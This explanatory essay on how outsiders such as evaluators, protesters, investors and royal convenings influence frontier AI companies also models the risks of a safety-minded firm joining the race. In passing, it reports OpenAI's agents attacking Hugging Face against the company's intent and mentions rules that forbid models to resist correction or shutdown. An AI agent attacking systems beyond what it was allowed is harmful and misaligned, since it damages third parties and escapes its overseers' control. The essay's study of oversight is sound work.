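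Amodei published his essay a few days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have affected the timing, but it probably wasn't the only cause of the essay. A long essay on company policy usually takes more than a few days to prepare, and Amodei would also have known about the employees' letter and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies can also use their power over staff. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

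Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right from what the two sides have published. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage cooperation. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an evaluator learns little from interviews if employees think they could be fired for talking. Access for outsiders and protection for employees therefore depend on each other more than one would expect from the separate debates about them.

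### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles has no technical role in AI and, as a constitutional monarch, no power to regulate it. In September 2026 he invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions and published ten principles on 4 December at a reception in Buckingham Palace. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop them.

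Some of the principles, such as serving people and the environment, are so general that no company would object to them. Others are more pointed, such as "technical power confers no right to govern". Another is that only humans may decide to kill or convict someone, or to deny someone care or liberty, and that they must make the decision themselves, not just approve it. The document also calls for international agreement on red lines, including AI that helps make biological weapons or copies itself without permission.

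It is unclear whether anyone has promised to follow the AI principles. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that no company formally signed them and that they carry no enforcement or duty to report. Royal sources treated the companies' help with drafting and their presence at the reception as signs of support. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), Ditchley says the principles are meant to set out values and limits for judging choices.

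Most of the principles are too vague to serve as a standard, but they might become norms if people start criticising companies for breaking them. The principle on human decisions has the best chance, because a journalist could ask whether a hospital or an army using a company's model keeps a person in charge.

The case shows that a host can bring fierce rivals together with prestige alone. The King did so twice in three months, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang came only to the first meeting. At Seoul in 2024, the companies accepted a task and a deadline, so METR could name those that missed the deadline. Nobody could make a similar list from the Dumfries House text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. If his officials turn one of the red lines into a commitment there, the royal meetings will have mattered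 more than the document suggests.

### Other levers for outsiders

These cases cover only some of the ways to influence a frontier company. Longer lists have as many as fifteen, including building tools the company can use, and suing, investing in, buying from, supplying or insuring it. These lists help people find options their own profession tends to overlook, but they don't rank the options by how well they work. Many of the economic options are open only to people with a lot of money or a product the company can't replace.

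Some advisers suggest that outsiders concentrate on the documents that specify how companies' models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. One sentence in such a document can affect the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive, and a company can adopt a good sentence without delaying a product. Companies have also asked for suggestions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reports that in 2025 the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec and changed some passages where they disagreed with it. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and gave the public six weeks to comment.

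A well-written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI didn't intend them to. Microsoft's draft requires models never to resist correction or shutdown, and Anthropic's rules already include a similar requirement. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the machine, but note that it doesn't settle which person decides to shut the model down or who is accountable for failing to do so. Work on these documents is probably most valuable for the many ordinary questions of honesty, privacy and political balance, where training already makes models follow instructions fairly well.

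Investors have used their power effectively, though mostly for purposes other than influencing norms. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but could halve the amount if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. That deadline helped force the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions meant to keep its nonprofit parent in control.

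In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a safety-minded funder, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined the board. This made an outsider an insider with authority over the company, but that authority turned out to be weak. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Altman, then took him back within five days when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. The researchers' bargaining power protected the chief executive, although it had seemed likely to help the cause of safety.

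Thirty million dollars would buy little influence over a frontier company today. Procurement looks more promising for outsiders, because governments already buy AI and can write conditions into a contract without passing a law. They could require an independent audit or notice of serious incidents. But they can also demand fewer restrictions, so procurement helps only if the people writing the contracts care about safety.

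### Cooperation and protest

People who work with companies and governments can point to the clearest successes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists several, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British testing institute, requirements in the EU's AI Act, and computing power that researchers secured for safety work inside AI companies.

Many of these gains didn't last. Trump rescinded the executive order, the EU postponed part of its law, and OpenAI dissolved its long-term safety team. Officials and executives had made these concessions without much public demand, so few voters or customers complained about the reversals.

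Protesters have won attention, but companies have so far publicly credited few concessions to them. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and activists in the Bay Area and India also fasted. That October the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined Prince Harry and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon in signing the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence (The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*). Despite this range of signatories, the leading companies kept trying to build superintelligence.

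That comparison is a little unfair to protest, because its main effects are often indirect. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular but made home insulation a much more prominent issue. More moderate groups then won policy changes. Something similar may have happened in AI. In September 2026, when the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, companies promised evaluators far more access than they had offered before. The attack caused more of that alarm than any demonstration did, but organised groups can keep a subject in the news after the original incident has faded.

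Protest also carries risks for people who share its aims. The writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would probably attach itself to simplistic proposals and make serious organisations look extreme by association. In 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that the company and police attributed to an activist. Stop AI and PauseAI, two of the main protest groups, both condemned violence. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is more hopeful and cites the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined popular support with work in Parliament. That campaign took twenty years to end the trade, a long time given how quickly AI is developing.

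The main danger of cooperation is that it gives a company credit for safety it hasn't achieved, which critics call safetywashing. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, thinks campaigners should know from experience with the oil industry not to let companies set the narrative. The worry also applies to evaluators. A company can announce that METR or Apollo is working in its offices, and most readers will never learn that the evaluator could see only one training run or speak freely only to approved staff.

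Refusing to cooperate would have avoided this problem, but it would also have left several weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring for someone else to find. An evaluator can reduce the risk by insisting on the right to publish unfavourable findings and to describe what it wasn't allowed to see. METR obtained both rights from Anthropic in October, after accepting much weaker terms from OpenAI that summer. An evaluator without those rights may still help a company fix its systems privately, but the company shouldn't get public credit for an independent check.

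## What models and arguments say about staying out

METR has never trained a frontier model, but it changed how frontier companies behave. It might have achieved more by building one, and Anthropic might have achieved as much by staying out. Case studies can't show whether either is true, because nobody can rerun the past five years with a different choice, so people usually turn to arguments and mathematical models instead. These show which facts determine how joining the frontier changes the overall risk, but they can't measure the change.

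### The case for joining

Anthropic explained its reasons in a 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, and Amodei has developed them in essays since. The argument has three premises:

1. Other organisations will build powerful AI whether or not a safety-minded company does.
2. Research on making AI safe needs the most capable models.
3. Rivals and governments listen more to a company at the frontier than to one outside it.

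Amodei concludes that by building AI carefully, Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. The premises alone don't establish this, because he also accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Someone could believe all three premises and still think that the extra speed does more harm than the research and influence do good.

### Whether others would build it anyway

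In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Many others want to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. That count overstates the competition, since few of those programmes have come near the frontier.

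The gap between the leaders is more informative. Amodei estimates that the top American companies are a few months apart and that American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If he is right, powerful AI would be delayed by months at most if one American company withdrew in 2026. Similarly, France, Britain and Japan reprocessed nuclear fuel even though the United States held back.

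This is a weaker justification for entering in 2021, when Anthropic started, because the field was smaller then and Anthropic's own success helped create the close race that now makes withdrawal look pointless. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar point about rival powers. Supporters of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that the gains from racing may be smaller than supporters think. A country could serve its own interest by holding back if that made its rival more cautious.

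Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, and why such a lead should matter more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. Amodei's case for staying ahead needs an answer to these questions, because a short Chinese lead might be tolerable.

The best reply to the charge that Anthropic accelerates the field is that one more company adds little speed if rivals would build the same models within months. But a company that aims to lead can't rely on that reply completely, because leading means building some things before anyone else would have.

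### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

In *Core Views*, Anthropic argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need such systems to make progress. Amodei made a related argument in his September essay, comparing the study of alignment risks in the models of 2023 to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The comparison supports working on frontier models now but undermines the case for having done so earlier. If researchers could learn so little from the models of 2023, Anthropic's main gain from building them was the position it held later.

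Some early work did produce useful science. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei cited Anthropic's investment in mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside a model to find out why it does what it does. He also described the years since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company as almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of building AI. But it was a poor experiment, because the two companies copied each other and competed for the same staff throughout.

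Researchers can also study a strong model without owning it. METR and the British AI Security Institute found weaknesses in companies' systems, and anyone can download an open-weight model and examine how it works. Ownership matters most during training. According to Mathur, Anthropic is improving its training data and checking, before it adopts new algorithms, whether they would make its models harder to monitor. An outside evaluator can only criticise such choices. Researchers therefore have a real need to own the strongest models when they study how to train them safely, and much less need when they study whether a finished model is safe.

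### Whether others listen to frontier companies

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the best-documented example of its influence, when most observers considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model. ARC Evals, which supplied most of the framework's design, had no model of its own.

A frontier company has a clearer advantage with governments, because it sees new dangers early and can demonstrate them. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model that posed serious cybersecurity risks, as proof that AI is now of "global and national strategic consequence". He writes that weaker policies had felt like all that was possible until such evidence appeared. A nonprofit warning about a hypothetical model couldn't have caused the same alarm. But Anthropic created the danger along with the evidence, and if rivals are only months behind, one of them would soon have supplied similar evidence.

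A company can also use its access to ask for weaker rules. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After critics objected, an Anthropic official said the company would revise that part, and by the end of November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Outside critics probably influenced the company's position more than the company influenced Congress.

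### What staying out costs

The losses differ by actor. The table compares a safety-minded company that could have entered the race, a university researcher and a government.

| | Company | University researcher | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Needs rivals' permission to study unreleased ones | Mostly limited to public products and open-weight models | Relies on voluntary agreements until a law requires access |
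| Compute | Can rent enough for experiments but not for frontier training | Depends on grants and shared machines | Could buy more, if voters and ministers agreed |
| Skilled staff | Loses people who want to train the strongest models | Loses graduates to much better-paid jobs | Can offer public service but rarely matching pay |
| Early evidence | Usually learns of new dangers after its rivals do | Often learns of them at release | Can learn before release if companies cooperate |
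| Standing | Can't set an example in training or release | Has independence but little bargaining power | Keeps its power to legislate |

Companies own most of what appears in the first two rows. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 to companies, up from 60 percent a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew of, up from 40 percent in 2019.

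Spending has grown since. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the company's prospectus. Its 2025 computing bill was roughly 80 times the British institute's whole annual budget, which was about £66 million. That comparison makes the institute look weaker than it is, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Testers are usually most short of time with the model before release, and more money wouldn't necessarily get them more of it.

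The government loses the least by not building. It can still pass laws, license products and exclude companies from its market, as Britain did with embryo research. A university researcher loses a lot of access, but would probably not gain much influence by joining a company with thousands of employees. The safety-minded company loses the most, because training and releasing a model carefully is the one thing outsiders can't demonstrate.

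Staying out also has benefits that the table omits. A researcher who doesn't work for a frontier company can publish without that company's approval, and a funder can spend the same money on evaluation instead, both without adding another competitor to the race.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could make developers careless even if none of them wanted a disaster. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

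A team with skill *c* and precautions *s* scores *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than skimping on precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

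Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With five teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formula gives a safety level of 2/5, or 0.4. If one team cuts its safety from 0.40 to 0.39, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2, or 0.005. Winning is worth about 0.4 to it, so its expected payoff rises by 0.002. But it would have won a fifth of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The two effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to make the cut. At a safety level of 0.4, the winner has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, although every team would be better off if all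 chose complete safety.

With the same *e* and *μ*, two teams would choose complete safety and the risk would be zero. The risk rises to 33 percent with three teams, 50 percent with four and 60 percent with five, but an eleventh team adds only about 2 percentage points. In this version of the model, an early entrant therefore adds much more risk than a late one.

The next table gives the chance of disaster for different levels of enmity and information, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 2.

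| Enmity and teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e* = 1, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, five teams | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, lower enmity always reduces the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one possible way to lower enmity, a promise by companies to share extreme profits from AI. A team that will receive part of the winner's profits has less reason to fear losing.

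Information increases the risk because a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake. Extra teams can lower the risk, though, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is likely to be very capable and to feel no need to cut corners.

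### What the race model leaves out

The model's most important omission for the joining argument is that it doesn't let teams copy each other's safety practices. In the model, a careful team helps only by winning, which is unlikely because its precautions slow it down.

With four teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a fifth team always chose complete safety and the others didn't react, it would win only about 5 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 48 percent. An ordinary fifth team would raise the chance to 60 percent, but a drop of about two points is still a small benefit from building an entire company. The careful team could do much more good if its rivals adopted its methods, or if its research made precautions cheaper for everyone.

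Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single decision and a single winner. Later models divide the race into rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful teams pay for precautions and move more slowly, while careless teams risk a setback that becomes more likely the more often they skip precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that someone exposes a careless team, whose product then earns nothing. Suppose a careless team moves twice as fast as a careful rival and so gets two-thirds of the market in that round instead of half. Ignoring the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, the team earns less on average by being careless once the chance of exposure exceeds 25 percent. Evaluators and journalists can raise that chance without having a frontier model of their own.

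*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which two teams are either always safe or always unsafe. If an always-unsafe team has less than about a 52 percent chance of losing everything, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92 percent, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. Between those figures both outcomes are stable, and the result depends on what each team expects the other to do. An example set by a respected company, or a promise at a summit, could matter a lot in that middle range and very little outside it. The thresholds depend on the game's payoffs and are not estimates for AI. The experiment's main finding is that falling behind drives unsafe development, so a company that extends its lead could make its rivals more reckless.

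In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can go. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main type Fudenberg and Koh study. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or hold themselves back ("pacing"). When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium of this type.

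Even selfish firms might hold back if racing is risky enough. Suppose two evenly matched firms each increase their profits by 5 percent a year when both develop at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Both firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety research once racing carries a disaster risk above 2.5 percent a year. They may still race, because a firm that speeds up alone also takes profit from its rival.

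Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information from the 2013 model. In their model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. Teams in the 2013 model can't respond, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. The newer model is more realistic on this point because AI companies make repeated decisions and watch each other. It supports using embedded evaluators and publishing reports on internal models. But it has only two firms, and adding more could make restraint harder to sustain.

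### A break-even example

The models leave out either the entrant's influence on its rivals' practices or its effect on the number of competitors. A simple calculation of risk, using illustrative numbers, can include both.

Suppose a new company adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster by speeding up the race. If every rival copied all of its safety practices, the chance would fall by 5 points. With partial copying, the drop would be proportionally smaller.

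| Copying rate | Added by joining | Removed by copying | Net change in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2 points | 0 points | +2 points |
| 20% | 2 points | 1 point | +1 point |
| 40% | 2 points | 2 points | 0 |
| 60% | 2 points | 3 points | −1 point |
| 100% | 2 points | 5 points | −3 points |

The break-even copying rate is 2/5, or 40 percent. If the company added only half a point of risk, the rate would fall to 10 percent. If its practices could remove at most 1 point, joining would do harm even if everyone copied them.

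Only copying that the company caused should count. If 60 percent of rivals adopted a practice, but half of those would have done so anyway because a government or METR had asked them to, the relevant rate is 30 percent. Joining would then increase the risk by half a point. This distinction matters for safety frameworks because the Seoul summit explains much of their spread without Anthropic's example.

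Rivals also copy some practices more readily than others. Publishing a framework might account for 0.5 of the 5 points, better safeguards against misuse for 1.5, and slowing down when a model looks dangerous for 3. If rivals copy these at rates of 80, 40 and 10 percent respectively, copying removes only 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.3 points. Joining then still makes things worse, even though the average copying rate of 43 percent looks high enough. Anthropic's record looks roughly like this. Rivals have widely adopted frameworks and adopted some safeguards, but there is little sign so far that they have copied its promises to stop. Nobody knows the real point values.

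### Objections to joining

Mowshowitz complains that rivals copy Anthropic's speed along with its inadequate safety practices. In the example's terms, he believes, in effect, that the company adds more than 2 points and could remove far fewer than 5.

METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Tech Trenches, METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Rivals now use AI in their research too, so these figures don't show how much slower the field would be without Anthropic. But using AI in research makes any lead more valuable, because a company can use each new model to build the next.

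Another worry is commercial dependence, and Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence for it. The company has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That is an average of at least $45 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. A company with those bills can pause briefly but can't easily stop selling AI. Amodei wants legislation to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

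Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't outvote them on those matters. But the founders still need customers, and they could still come to see the company's success as necessary for safety. David Hsu, a management professor at the Wharton School, said in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

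Staying out doesn't guarantee independence either. An evaluator such as METR relies on AI companies for access, and a university department may rely on them for grants and jobs. Their dependence is smaller than a frontier company's, though, since METR could lose a company's cooperation without defaulting on billions of dollars in contracts.

The most practical objection is that a safety-minded company could have influence from second place. Amodei concedes that his strategy would still work to some extent, and Anthropic's first framework spread while the company was behind. A follower can still recruit researchers, publish safety methods and give evaluators access, and it pushes the frontier forward less. But it would give up some customers and money, and it could not delay the most advanced model because someone else would be building it.

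It's hard to stay in second place on purpose, though. A company that aims to be three months behind may end up a year behind if a rival has a breakthrough, and its best researchers may leave. A company close behind can also push the leader to hurry, as in the 2013 model, where a close second team made the leader less careful.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted better security and alignment and wasn't reacting to a specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic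 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, about 2 percent of its staff, including some senior technical leaders. It also reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers.

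In a comment on that post, RogerDearnaley called the company's position rational. He argued that someone who thinks a rival would handle AI less safely should want everyone to slow down, but shouldn't stop alone unless disaster looks inevitable. He also noted that OpenAI had slowed by about the same amount that autumn because of its own safety problems. That makes the delay look less damaging, because a leader loses little of its lead when its closest competitor is also delayed.

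The financial cost is hard to estimate, but a rough upper limit is six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate, or nearly $8 billion. Anthropic would lose only a fraction of that because it kept selling its existing models, and it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The damage to its competitive position could be more serious. In its October prospectus, the company warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports.

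In the same prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had delayed a new model's pretraining for more than a month. Tech Trenches therefore argues that the company presented the same delay to investors as a risk and then, after its stock market debut on 19 November, to the public as leadership. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

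Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. A reply suggested that an employee would expose a fake pause. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to check whether the pause was real, and a short public statement from them would be better evidence than either guess.

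Suspicion about the timing of Anthropic's warnings goes back to June, when the company called for an industry-wide slowdown a few days after reportedly filing confidentially for its stock market listing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out how close together the two events were, and Tech Trenches lists several more warnings that came near a product launch or a financing. Anthropic releases models and raises money so often that almost anything it publishes will fall near one or the other, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Self-interest is still a plausible motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company asking for a slower pace was winning the race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

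Investors didn't visibly punish Anthropic's six-week delay. When OpenAI paused training in August, Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's extra monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitored. Heath also expected that a listed company would have seen a strong market reaction. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of its announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest that they didn't consider it a disaster.

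People who want a ban on superintelligence object instead that a six-week delay still ends with a more powerful model, and that Amodei continues to call a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, who praised several of the company's steps, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely. These critics think an orderly delay could even do harm by making the race look responsible.

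Anthropic's earlier decision to delay Mythos is better evidence of what a leader loses by holding back. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models then compared less well with OpenAI's and its quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45 percent, though he also mentions unpopular models, data-retention problems and the season as possible reasons. By late October he thought Claude Opus 5.5 had put the company back in front. A leader can apparently lose months and recover, at least when its rivals have problems too.

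Anthropic has also said it would accept a longer wait if every frontier company had to do the same. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.
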